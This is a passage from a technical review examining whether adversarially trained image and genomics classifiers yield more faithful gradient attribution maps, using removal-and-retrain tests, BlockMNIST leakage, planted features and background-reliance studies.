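The most direct reply to the objection is to use the gradient of the probability, the loss or the difference between any two logits, because $g$ cancels out of each of these. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of $f_+ - f_-$ is $(1, -0.8)$ in all three versions. The objection therefore does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues, who used the gradient of the loss, or to Zhang and Zhu, who used that of the log-probability. It also does not apply to Han and colleagues, whose networks have no softmax, so adding $g$ to the outputs would change the predictions.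 It does apply to Bhusal and colleagues, who used the logit of the predicted class. Margeloiu and colleagues appear to have used a logit as well.

The problem is a practical one for those two studies, because adversarial training attacks and then reduces a loss that does not contain $g$. Training therefore does not directly clean up the part of the logit gradient that all the classes share, and any improvement there is a side effect. ROS has the same weakness, because $g$ changes both the map and the logits in the ROS denominator. Subtracting the average logit from each logit before taking the gradient would remove the ambiguity without retraining.

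Switching to the loss only partly answers the objection. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a faint, fast ripple to the loss, like the one in the earlier one-pixel score, can change the derivatives a great deal while hardly changing the loss. This distortion is easier to detect, though. A ripple that stays between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ can keep a slope of $s$ only over a distance of $2\epsilon/s$, so the gradient has to change quickly, and the cosine between gradients at nearby images would reveal it.

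Two networks can also give the same outputs on every real image and still have different loss gradients at pixels that never vary, such as the black corners of MNIST images. Adversarial training reduces how much those gradients can differ.

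## Checking that the highlighted pixels drive the prediction

The radiologists could judge whether a map highlighted the disease, but not whether the network had used the highlighted pixels. Removal tests are meant to check this by deleting pixels and measuring how far accuracy falls. Robust networks usually do better than standard ones on these tests, although some versions of the test hardly involve the network that produced the map.

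### Deleting pixels with and without retraining

A typical removal test has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every image and rank the pixels from highest to lowest.
2. Replace a fraction of the highest-ranked pixels, say 10%, with a neutral value such as the dataset's average colour.
3. Either run the original network on the altered test images, or alter the training images in the same way, train a new network on them and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
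4. Repeat with larger fractions and plot accuracy against the fraction removed.

When the highest-ranked pixels are deleted first, a faster drop in accuracy indicates a better map. Some tests instead delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, so accuracy should stay high if the map is good.

Running the original network takes little compute, but a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is very different from the images it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this difference in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed largely because it had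 not been trained on images like them.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the pixels that the attribution map ranks highest and trains a new network on the altered images, so that images with missing pixels are no longer unfamiliar to the network being tested. Because the new network has different weights, ROAR measures how much information about the class the remaining pixels hold, rather than how much the original network relied on the removed ones. The original network is used only to rank the pixels.

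Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with artificial data in which only four of 16 features carry information about the class. They deleted the other 12 first, which should be the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They count this against the test without retraining. But all 16 features share a noise term, and the best linear model uses the 12 to cancel it, so they are suppressors like the second pixel of the two-pixel classifier. Deleting them disrupts that model, but a new model can cancel the noise with the other four features. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on the 12 features, and the test with retraining correctly showed that the data could still predict the class without them.

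### Reading a removal curve

The accuracies in this table are invented. They show two maps tested by retraining, for a network that starts at 90%.

| Pixels removed | Random ranking | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 80% | 89% |
| 30% | 86% | 71% | 87% |
| 50% | 82% | 62% | 85% |
| 70% | 76% | 52% | 80% |
| 90% | 65% | 40% | 72% |

Map B is worse than a random ranking at finding the pixels that drive the prediction. Removing 90% of the pixels in its order lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points, which looks respectable by itself, but removing 90% at random lowers it by 25. Averaged over the five rows, accuracy is 18.4 points lower with map A than with the random ranking, and 3.2 points higher with map B.

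Real maps can do as badly as map B. On ImageNet and two other datasets, Hooker and colleagues found that plain gradients ranked pixels no better than random, and often worse. They also did no better than an edge detector that ignores the network. Squaring the gradients made them slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of absolute values, so the original ranking presumably depended on the gradients' signs. Maps usually show absolute values, so their rankings are probably slightly better than random too.

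### How a map can score well for the wrong reason

The hole left by the deleted pixels can reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a task in which the class is the side of the image that an object is on. A good map ranks the object's pixels first, so the test deletes them, but a retrained network can still predict the class from the hole's position. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good map gets a bad score. Their remedy, ROAD, fills the hole with noisy values estimated from the surrounding pixels, making the hole hard to detect. They found that retraining then made little difference, and that skipping it reduced computation by up to 99%.

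The shape of the deleted region has another effect, which bears more directly on comparisons between standard and robust networks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each photograph in a standard bird dataset without using any network to choose the pixels. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but 28% when they formed a single rectangle, because a network can infer a scattered pixel from its neighbours but not the contents of a large block.

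Blurring a map makes its deleted regions more like blocks. Song and colleagues found that a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. Among unblurred maps, the smoothness of the deleted regions accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in retrained accuracy. Robust networks often have smoother maps than standard ones, so some of their advantage on ROAR may come from smoothness alone. A simple control is to blur the standard network's map until it is as smooth as the robust network's, then repeat the comparison.

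### Larger budgets and higher scores

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) used removal tests to evaluate adversarial training in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of fixed $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets and ranked pixels by the loss gradient. Their first score is the area above the ROAR curve minus the same area for a random ranking. Their second score uses KAR ("keep and retrain"), which deletes the lowest-ranked pixels, so it is the area below the curve minus the same area for a random ranking.

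Larger budgets gave higher scores on both tests, except that the plain gradients of $\ell_2$-trained networks did not follow the trend on KAR. Multiplying the gradient by the image improved the scores further. The paper gives the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget as 0.4, which is probably a misprint for 0.04. With the stated step size, 0.04 gives 20 steps, the same number as for $\ell_2$.

The scores rose as accuracy on clean images fell, with the same exception. For a given loss of accuracy, $\ell_2$ training did better on ROAR and $\ell_\infty$ training did better on KAR. Kim, Seo and Jeon infer that $\ell_2$ training is better at highlighting important pixels and $\ell_\infty$ training at identifying unimportant ones. That would fit the sparse maps that $\ell_\infty$ training produces. But they also describe the $\ell_2$ maps as smoother, and ROAR favours smooth maps, a bias exposed in another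 paper that Seo co-wrote. The claim about $\ell_2$ training therefore needs the blurring control.

They also suggested that robust gradients look better because adversarial training confines them to the manifold of natural images. To test this, they trained a generative network to compress and reconstruct images, and used the distance between an image and its reconstruction to estimate the image's distance from the manifold. Adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those for standard networks, and closer still when training allowed larger perturbations. Since an adversarial perturbation roughly follows the loss gradient, they concluded that adversarial training confines the gradient too. However, the perturbations in this test had an $\ell_2$ length of 12, while the largest allowed in CIFAR-10 training was 1.6. Over such a distance the attack follows many different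 gradients, so the result is only indirect evidence about the gradient at the original image.

Kim, Seo and Jeon conjecture that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the images vary little, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. The two-pixel classifier with partly correlated noise fits this conjecture, since adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget turns its gradient away from the low-variance direction, $(1, -1)$. Kim, Seo and Jeon tested the conjecture only on points in a plane. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, object that Ilyas and colleagues had shown that a similar claim fails in more than two dimensions. That claim is that the robust gradient lines up with the difference between the class averages. The manifold experiments of Srinivas and colleagues support the general idea more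 strongly.

### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

ROAR tests only the top of a ranking. Shah and colleagues test both ends by keeping $k$% of the pixels, blacking out the rest and retraining:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with the top } k\% \text{ kept} \;-\; \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\% \text{ kept}$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the largest.

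The experiments compared standard networks with networks adversarially trained under fixed $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budgets, and each score is the average of five runs. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10, which groups ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

| Dataset and network | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fully connected | Positive | Positive, about 10 to 30 points higher at $k = 10$ |
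| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | About zero | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Positive |

Scores rose with the budget on all four datasets. Three other convolutional architectures gave similar results at $k = 20$, with scores of about $-5$, 2 and 1 points for the standard models and about 15 for the robust ones. Filling the deleted pixels with noise, changing the retraining settings, or using the gradient of the loss made no important difference. The last check matters because Srinivas and Fleuret showed that the gradient of a logit can be changed arbitrarily without affecting any prediction.

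Shah and colleagues take the negative DiffROAR scores as evidence that a standard ResNet's gradients do not show what matters for its predictions. The original two-pixel classifier is a counterexample to this inference. Its score is $x_1 - 2x_2$, with $x_1 = y + 2n$ and $x_2 = n$, so the noise cancels and the classifier is always right. The gradient map describes this classifier exactly, and it ranks the pure-noise pixel first. If $n$ is Gaussian with variance 1, a new classifier reaches 50% accuracy with only that pixel and 69.1% with only the other, so DiffROAR is $-19.1$ points.

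With an $\ell_2$ budget above about 0.47, adversarial training makes the first pixel's weight the larger of the two. DiffROAR then rises to $+19.1$ points, while accuracy on clean images drops from 100% to about 84% or less. Each map is entirely faithful to its own classifier, and DiffROAR rises because the robust classifier depends on a pixel that is informative by itself.

The DiffROAR results are good evidence that robust networks' gradients point to pixels with information about the class, which is desirable in itself. They are weaker evidence that the gradients are faithful to the original network, because the test assumes, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original one.

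Shah and colleagues also ran the comparison without retraining, which tests the original network. The ResNets showed the same pattern as before, but both standard and robust fully connected networks scored above zero. They attribute the inconsistency to unnatural images and prefer the retrained results. Alternatively, the standard fully connected networks may have relied on their top-ranked pixels, even where those pixels were no more useful than others to a new network.

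### Images with one empty block

To avoid depending on retraining, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the class information was. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes.

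Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. But the standard networks' gradients were large in both blocks. After adversarial training with fixed $\ell_2$ budgets, the gradients were large only on the digit. The results were the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for this effect, in which the gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They tested the idea by always putting the digit at the top. The standard networks' gradients then did not highlight the null block, as expected if leakage was the cause. When the digit's position varied, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and three other attribution methods also highlighted the null block in standard networks, so the problem is not limited to the plain gradient.

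Whether the leaking map is wrong depends on how one interprets it. The gradient in the null block indicates whether the score would change if part of a digit appeared there. It would, because the digit is there in half of the training images. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but they object that a person looking at the map would wrongly conclude that the square pattern had influenced the prediction.

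BlockMNIST provides the strongest evidence that adversarial training can make a gradient map point to the right part of an image. It avoids the weaknesses of DiffROAR because it requires no retraining and the network can't use the null block to cancel noise in the digit. But it is an unusually easy case, since the robust networks lost almost no accuracy, whereas they usually lose a good deal on photographs. The test also only checks whether the map highlights the right block, so a map that traced the whole digit would pass even if the network distinguished 0 from 1 by a few pixels in the middle.

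### Why a simple network leaks

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem. In the simplest case an image has ten pixels. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the class, $+1$ or $-1$, and all the others are zero. The theorem concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. If gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin. There is a classifier of this kind whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal can appear and zero at the others. For the ten-pixel images it amounts to

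$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

This classifier is always right, but its gradient is 1 at all five positions for every image, so the map cannot show which position held the signal. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't guarantee that every network trained this way will learn it. In the experiments, though, standard networks did weight the five positions equally.

For robust networks they have only a conjecture. Up to a constant factor, the classifier they propose is

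$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\big]$$

Each term is zero unless its pixel is more than 1/3 away from zero. On a clean image, only the pixel with the signal passes that threshold, so only that pixel has a nonzero gradient.

A threshold helps against an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.35, which lowers every pixel of a positive-class image by 0.35. The plain sum falls from 1 to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, which gives the wrong class. With thresholds, the signal pixel still contributes $3 \times 0.65 - 1 = 0.95$ and the other four subtract only 0.05 each, so the total is 0.75 and the prediction stays correct. When Shah and colleagues trained wide networks against attacks of this size, the gradient singled out the signal pixel.

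The conjecture as stated cannot hold for budgets close to 0.5, because attacks larger than 0.4 fool this classifier. A higher threshold would fix the conjecture without changing the argument about the gradient.

The example also complicates the case against shattered gradients. The standard classifier's gradient is the same for every image, yet it leaks, highlighting places where the signal appears only in other images. The robust classifier's gradient changes from image to image because the signal's location changes. A steady gradient is useful between images that look alike, but the map should change when the evidence is in a different place.

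### Later tests

No one seems to have reported an outright failure to replicate the BlockMNIST result, but later results are less clear-cut. Gong and colleagues found that a larger $\ell_1$ penalty gave a lower DiffROAR score than a small one, whereas Shah and colleagues had found that scores rose steadily with the perturbation budget. Bhusal and colleagues also found that removal scores on CIFAR-10 were barely better for robust networks than for standard ones.

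Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) returned to BlockMNIST in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* and reported that a penalty on the input gradient leaves more leakage than their own method. Their method penalises the gradient of $\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$, the part of the logits that all the classes share. This weakens the comparison, because a network could satisfy their penalty and clean up its logit maps while classifying exactly as before.

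*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also measured leakage, using integrated gradients. An ordinary network with 99.17% accuracy leaked substantially. Robust training that regularises the attributions reduced the leakage only slightly and lowered accuracy notably. This method differs from the training used by Shah and colleagues, but the result is a reason not to expect every robust method to stop leakage.

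Recent work on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together, mostly tests networks without adversarial training. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared attribution methods on transformers and convolutional networks. One of its measures, faithfulness correlation, checks whether the pixels' scores predict how far the output falls when random groups of pixels are removed. For plain gradient maps, it was close to zero, between $-0.03$ and 0.05. A second removal-based measure ranged from $-0.05$ to 0.31 for the same maps, so whether they appear unfaithful depends on the test.

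The order of removal matters for transformers too. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests attribution methods by masking an image's 196 patches one at a time, without retraining the model. On ImageNet, the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored best when the least important patches were masked first, but a rival, AGCAM, scored slightly better when the most important were masked first. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports similar conflicts between the two orders for ROAR and for most tests without retraining. It adds that even ROAD's results vary with the model, the dataset and the length of training.

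Nobody seems to have published DiffROAR or BlockMNIST results for adversarially trained transformers, or for any network trained on minimal-norm perturbations. BlockMNIST would take less compute than DiffROAR because it needs only one standard and one robust network, with no retraining.

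## Checking the maps against features known to define the class

BlockMNIST allows only a coarse check, because a map passes if it highlights the correct half of the image. Other datasets, in which researchers either planted the class features or measured them independently of the network, allow a finer one. On most of these datasets, maps from robust networks match the known features better than maps from standard networks do. The main evidence against robust networks comes from photographs, where many of them depend more on the background than standard networks do.

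### Planted activity in artificial brain images

The artificial brain images of McClure and colleagues measure 32 by 32 pixels and have nine small squares where "activity" can appear. Three squares are active in only one of the three classes, three in two classes and three in all of them. Every pixel has independent random noise. The answer key for a class is its noise-free template minus the average of the three templates, so squares active in every class cancel out. A map's score is its pixel-by-pixel correlation with the key.

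This key matches what the best possible classifier would use. With independent noise of equal variance, the gradient of a class's log-probability is proportional to

$$\mu_c - \sum_k p_k\,\mu_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is the template of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. Whenever the other two classes are equally likely, this is proportional to the key. With smooth noise, the best classifier would also use background pixels to cancel the noise, and even a perfectly faithful map would lose marks.

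McClure and colleagues trained networks on three-step attacks with a fixed $\ell_2$ budget of 1, compared with a distance of 6 between the templates of two classes. They compared these networks with standard ones, with networks trained on random noise of up to the same size, and with SmoothGrad. When the squares stayed in place, a simple classifier that correlates each image with the class averages had the best maps, and the adversarially trained networks generally came next. When the squares shifted by up to a pixel between images, the adversarially trained networks had the best maps. Every model classified every test image correctly, so accuracy could not be used to judge the maps.

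A faithful map can still score badly here because the class features are redundant. A network could use only the three squares that are specific to one class and ignore the squares shared by two classes. It would be right more than 99.99% of the time, yet its exact gradient would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the key.

McClure and colleagues repeated the comparison on real scans recorded during seven mental tasks, with 95 people in the test set. This time they had only an approximate key, which was each person's activity during a task minus that person's average over all tasks. The $\ell_2$ budget of 95 amounts to only a tenth of a standard deviation per voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel). The robust convolutional network was about as accurate as the standard one (98.1% versus 98.4%), and its maps matched the key significantly better than those of any other method.

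Some of that advantage may come from the key being a difference of averages, since training on $\ell_2$ perturbations turns a linear classifier's weights towards the difference between the class averages. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier that uses only class averages matched the key worst on the real scans.

Their algorithm trains with a fixed perturbation budget, not with the minimal-norm perturbations that Munroe and colleagues' description suggests. It takes steps of random length along the gradient, shortens the perturbation whenever it exceeds the budget, and never searches for the class boundary.

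### Planted motifs in DNA

Networks in genomics take a DNA sequence and predict, for example, whether a certain protein will bind to it. The feature that defines the class is often a motif, a short pattern that the protein recognises. In *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics*, Koo, Qian and colleagues (2019) planted motifs in artificial sequences so they could check whether a map highlighted the right letters.

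Deeper networks predicted the class better, but their maps recovered the motifs less well. Regularisation, random noise in the training data and adversarial training all improved the maps significantly, especially with small datasets. Because three such different methods helped, the results are evidence for robustness in general more than for adversarial perturbations in particular. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) also obtained clearer motifs by changing only the first layer's activation function.

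If a sequence contains several motifs, a network may not need all of them, so a motif may be missing from the map because the network ignores it. Perturbations are also harder to interpret for sequences than for photographs. Networks usually receive each letter as four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Adding small amounts to these numbers produces mixtures, such as 95% A and 5% C, that no real sequence contains.

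A network can also do well without learning the motif properly. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) describes a standard convolutional network that reached 88% accuracy on sequences defined by the SPI1 protein's motif. Sequences that lacked the motif but still strongly activated the network's filters were easy to construct. A faithful map of such a sequence would highlight the false pattern that activated the filters. Anyone comparing the map with the known motif would call the map wrong, although the network is at fault.

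### Shrinking brain regions in Alzheimer's disease

Nobody can plant a disease in a patient, but repeated scans show which parts of a brain have shrunk. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Saliency Map for Alzheimer's Disease Classifier*, use this as an answer key. They divide each brain into 95 regions, add up the loss gradient within each region and divide by the region's size. The volume change score, or VCS, correlates these values with the change in each region's volume between visits, then averages over patients:

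$$\mathrm{VCS} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \mathrm{corr}_n\big(S_{n,i},\, \Delta V_{n,i}\big)$$

$S_{n,i}$ is the gradient value for region $n$ in patient $i$, $\Delta V_{n,i}$ is the change in volume, and the correlation is computed across regions.

They trained three-dimensional convolutional networks on 1,106 scans of 336 patients and 1,830 scans of 330 healthy people from ADNI, a long-running Alzheimer's study. They also tested accuracy on MIRIAD, AIBL and OASIS3, but could compute the VCS only on ADNI because the other collections lacked the necessary follow-up data. "FGSM" in the table means training on perturbations made by repeating the fast gradient sign method over several steps, within a fixed but unstated size limit. "Masking" means also hiding blocks of the brain late in training, sometimes the blocks with the largest gradients.

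| Training | VCS (ADNI) | Accuracy (ADNI) | Patients recognised (ADNI) | Patients recognised (OASIS3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.32 | 85.7% | 61.8% | 23.7% |
| FGSM | 0.51 | 88.2% | 73.6% | 43.3% |
| FGSM and masking | 0.60 | 90.2% | 88.4% | 87.6% |

The rise from 0.32 to 0.51 is large, but adversarial perturbations may not deserve all the credit. The loss function also appears to include the term

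$$\|\nabla_x L(x, y) - \nabla_x L(x', y)\|_2^2$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed scan. This penalises a gradient that changes between nearby inputs, which makes it a direct penalty on shattering. An experiment with the perturbations but without this term would show how much each contributes. The printed formula for the attack also raises the loss for the wrong diagnosis, which would make the scan easier to classify. That is probably a misprint, because a figure caption describes a healthy person's scan that the network misclassifies after the perturbation.

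The networks also differed in quality. The standard network missed more than a third of the patients in ADNI and three quarters of those in OASIS3. Its VCS may therefore be low because it had learned little about the disease, rather than because its maps were noisy.

The network receives one scan at a time, so it can use how small a region is but not how fast the region is shrinking. Features other than shrinkage could also separate the groups. A region that had already shrunk before the first visit could be excellent evidence of disease and hardly change afterwards. The formula also divides the gradient by the region's size but apparently not the volume change, so large regions have more influence on the score. A region of 60,000 voxels that loses 1% changes by more voxels than one of 3,000 that loses 10%. The VCS is therefore better for comparing networks on the same patients than for measuring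 how correct any one map is.

### Object and background in photographs

Studies of photographs usually use the object itself as a proxy for the class feature. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) outlined the object by hand in 1,200 images from STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their signal-to-noise ratio for each map was the average attribution on the object divided by the average attribution on the background.

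The experiments compared standard training with PGD training in three architectures, using ten PGD steps and a fixed perturbation budget of 0.13. The paper does not name the norm, but the budget was probably the common $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 applied to standardised pixels, because 0.13 is about 8/255 divided by 0.24, a typical standard deviation for pixel values. PGD training lowered clean accuracy on STL-10 by 5 to 14 percentage points.

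The ratio was higher for robust networks with five of the six attribution methods, including the plain gradient. The exception was guided backpropagation, which passes only positive contributions back to the pixels. Santos and colleagues used integrated gradients for the example images they examined most closely, and the main change in those images was lower attribution on the background. With the plain gradient and two related methods, the robust networks' ratio also rose significantly with their confidence in the prediction.

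Santos and colleagues also found that maps from networks trained on two attacks resembled each other more than maps from networks trained with two standard optimisers did. This suggests that robust networks use similar features. It doesn't show that those features are the ones that define the class, since two networks that both rely on the sky to recognise aeroplanes would also have similar maps.

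The object is rarely the only thing in a photograph that predicts the class. Aeroplanes tend to appear against sky and ships on water, so a network can classify both fairly well from the background. A high signal-to-noise ratio is good evidence that the map concentrates on the object, but testing whether the network also relies mainly on the object requires changing the background.

### Evidence that robust networks rely more on backgrounds

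*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports such tests on 20 adversarially trained ResNets, with standard ResNets as the baseline. The adversarial training used ImageNet and fixed perturbation budgets, either $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.25 to 5 or $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The tests measured accuracy and did not involve attribution maps.

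One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from either another image of the same class or an image of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions, called the background gap, shows how much the network depends on a matching background. The gap was larger than the baseline for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For the ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

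Another test used Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which 95% of the training images show water birds over water or land birds over land. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on it. Swapping the backgrounds then hurt all of the $\ell_2$ networks and 60% of the $\ell_\infty$ networks more than it hurt the standard ones.

Poor object recognition could explain part of this, because any network that is worse at recognizing objects may rely more on the background. The ResNet-50 with the budget of 5 had a clean accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for the standard one. But at least five of the six $\ell_2$ networks with budgets of 1 or less also had larger background gaps, and they had lost less than eight percentage points of clean accuracy. A useful control would be a standard network undertrained to matching accuracy, like the one Zhang and Zhu used in their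 texture tests.

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with linear regression. Their data has core features, which determine the output, and spurious features, which are correlated with the core ones but add nothing once those are known. With weights $\theta$ and a root-mean-square error of $\sigma_\theta$ on clean data, the expected loss under attack is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}, \quad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$$

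Without an attack, the best weights on the spurious features are zero. An attack makes the loss also depend on the dual norm of the weights. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the model can reduce that norm by spreading its weights over several correlated features, including spurious ones. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can perturb every feature by the maximum amount at once, so spreading the weights helps only if the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the core ones.

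A variant of the two-pixel classifier shows how large the effect can be. The first pixel represents the object and the second represents the background. Both have a class mean of 1, so either one alone gives information about the class. Their noise is independent, with a variance of 0.1 for the object and 1 for the background. Swapping the background gives the second pixel the mean of the opposite class.

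| Training | Weights (object, background) | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, swapped background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $(1, 0.10)$ | 99.95% | 99.7% |
| $\ell_2$, $\epsilon \approx 1.04$ | $(1, 0.55)$ | 99.3% | 76% |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.9$ | $(1, 0.10)$ | 99.95% | 99.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.9$, background values tripled | $(1, 0.23)$ | 98.7% | 65% |

Training with an $\ell_2$ budget effectively adds an equal amount to both variances, so the object loses most of its advantage in precision. An $\ell_\infty$ budget subtracts the same amount from both class means and doesn't change the ratio of the weights. If we triple the background's values, though, the same budget removes a smaller share of its mean, and the weight on the background rises to 0.23, compared with 0.03 for a standard classifier trained on the same data.

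In the earlier version of the example, the second pixel only cancelled noise, and adversarial training dimmed it in the gradient map. In this version it carries information about the class, and $\ell_2$ training brightens it from a tenth of the object's value to more than half. Both maps describe their classifiers exactly. A map that highlights the water behind a water bird may be just as accurate, and replacing it with one that highlights the bird would hide the network's weakness.

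### Why the two results can both be true

Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their results might contradict an earlier study by Moayeri and others, which also found robust networks more sensitive to backgrounds. They object that that study gave no uncertainty estimates and seemed to cover few training budgets for robust ResNets. The 20-network study answers at least the second objection.

The two kinds of test also measure different things. An average of absolute gradients counts noise at full strength, even though noise largely cancels when the whole background changes. Suppose the background has 900 pixels. A standard network gives each a weight of 1 or −1 at random, and a robust network gives each a weight of 0.5. The robust network's map is half as bright there, yet brightening every background pixel by 0.1 changes its score by 45, while the standard network's score typically changes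 by about 3.

Reducing the noise can thus improve the signal-to-noise ratio while the network comes to depend more on the background. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in real networks. A simple test would be to measure both the ratio and the background gap for the same networks.

### Telling a bad map from a bad model

When a map highlights the wrong feature, the map may be inaccurate, or the network may really rely on that feature. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by planting a cue in the input, because they know where the cue is and can measure how much the network depends on it without using a map.

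Moayeri and colleagues planted a cue in CIFAR-10, though for another purpose. They tinted most images of five classes red and most images of the other five green by adding 0.25 to one colour channel, then gave ResNet-18s standard training. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the attacked images kept their tint. This is less surprising given that the tint has an $\ell_2$ length of 8 over 1,024 pixels, far more than an attacker with a typical CIFAR-10 budget can remove.

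A tint covers the whole image, so it cannot show whether a map points to the right place. A small square works better:

1. Add a square of fixed brightness to 95% of the training images of one class and 5% of the others. Vary its position, since a network can treat pixels that never change as a constant.
2. Train a standard and a robust network on these images. Train a second pair on images where the square appears equally often in every class.
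3. Add the square to unmarked test images and remove it from marked ones, and count how often the prediction changes.
4. For marked images, divide the square's share of the map's total brightness by its share of the area. A 4-by-4 square covers 1.6% of a 32-by-32 image, so if it receives 20% of the brightness, the ratio is 12.8.
5. Compare this ratio with the one for the second pair of networks, because the square's sharp edges may attract some gradient even when it is uninformative.

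| | Map highlights the square | Map leaves the square dark |
|---|---|---|
| Square changes the prediction | Good map of a bad model | Bad map |
| Square does not change the prediction | Bad map | Good map, and the model ignores the cue |

A gradient map can miss a square that the network relies on if the score has levelled off and no longer responds to slight changes in the square's brightness. On images without a square, the map may highlight the places where one could have appeared, like the leakage in BlockMNIST, so those images need a separate check.

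The cue's strength should be chosen relative to the training budget. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, which is enough for an attacker to erase a square only 0.02 brighter than its surroundings, so a robust network will probably learn to ignore that square. The attacker can't erase a square 0.25 brighter, and the network may come to rely on it more than a standard network would. Testing only the faint square would therefore suggest that adversarial training eliminates reliance on false cues, while testing only the bright one could suggest that it causes such reliance. Minimal-norm training has no single budget, so the size of the change the square makes to the image should instead be compared with the distances to the class boundary measured during training.

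## Choosing between retraining, smoothing the map and other designs

Averaging or filtering a gradient map leaves the model's weights unchanged. Adversarial training produces a different model, so the new map explains that model's decisions rather than the original's. The choice therefore depends first on which model people need to understand, and then on compute and accuracy.

### Which model the map explains

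In the two-pixel problem with partly correlated noise, the standard classifier scores an image as $x_1 - 0.8x_2$, while one trained with a large enough $\ell_\infty$ budget uses $x_1$ alone. They classify about 15% of images differently, and the standard classifier is right on seven eighths of those. For these images, the robust classifier's map explains a different decision from the one the standard classifier made.

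The robust map can mislead even where the classifiers agree. Both assign the image $(0.5, -1)$ to the positive class. The second pixel contributes $0.8$ of the standard classifier's score of $0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3$, but it is black in the robust map.

Retraining changes the model being explained. This doesn't matter if the robust model will be deployed, because its map then explains the decisions people will act on. It matters a great deal in an audit of an existing model, for instance after a missed diagnosis, because retraining may remove the fault the auditor is looking for. In Margeloiu and colleagues' skin-lesion experiments, for example, an auditor who saw only the maps from networks trained with a larger perturbation budget would not suspect that a network trained with a smaller budget might have relied on hairs.

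The same problem affects models designed to be interpretable. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out that such a model could stand in for an existing one and explain it only if it copied the existing model's behaviour on every possible input, which is difficult.

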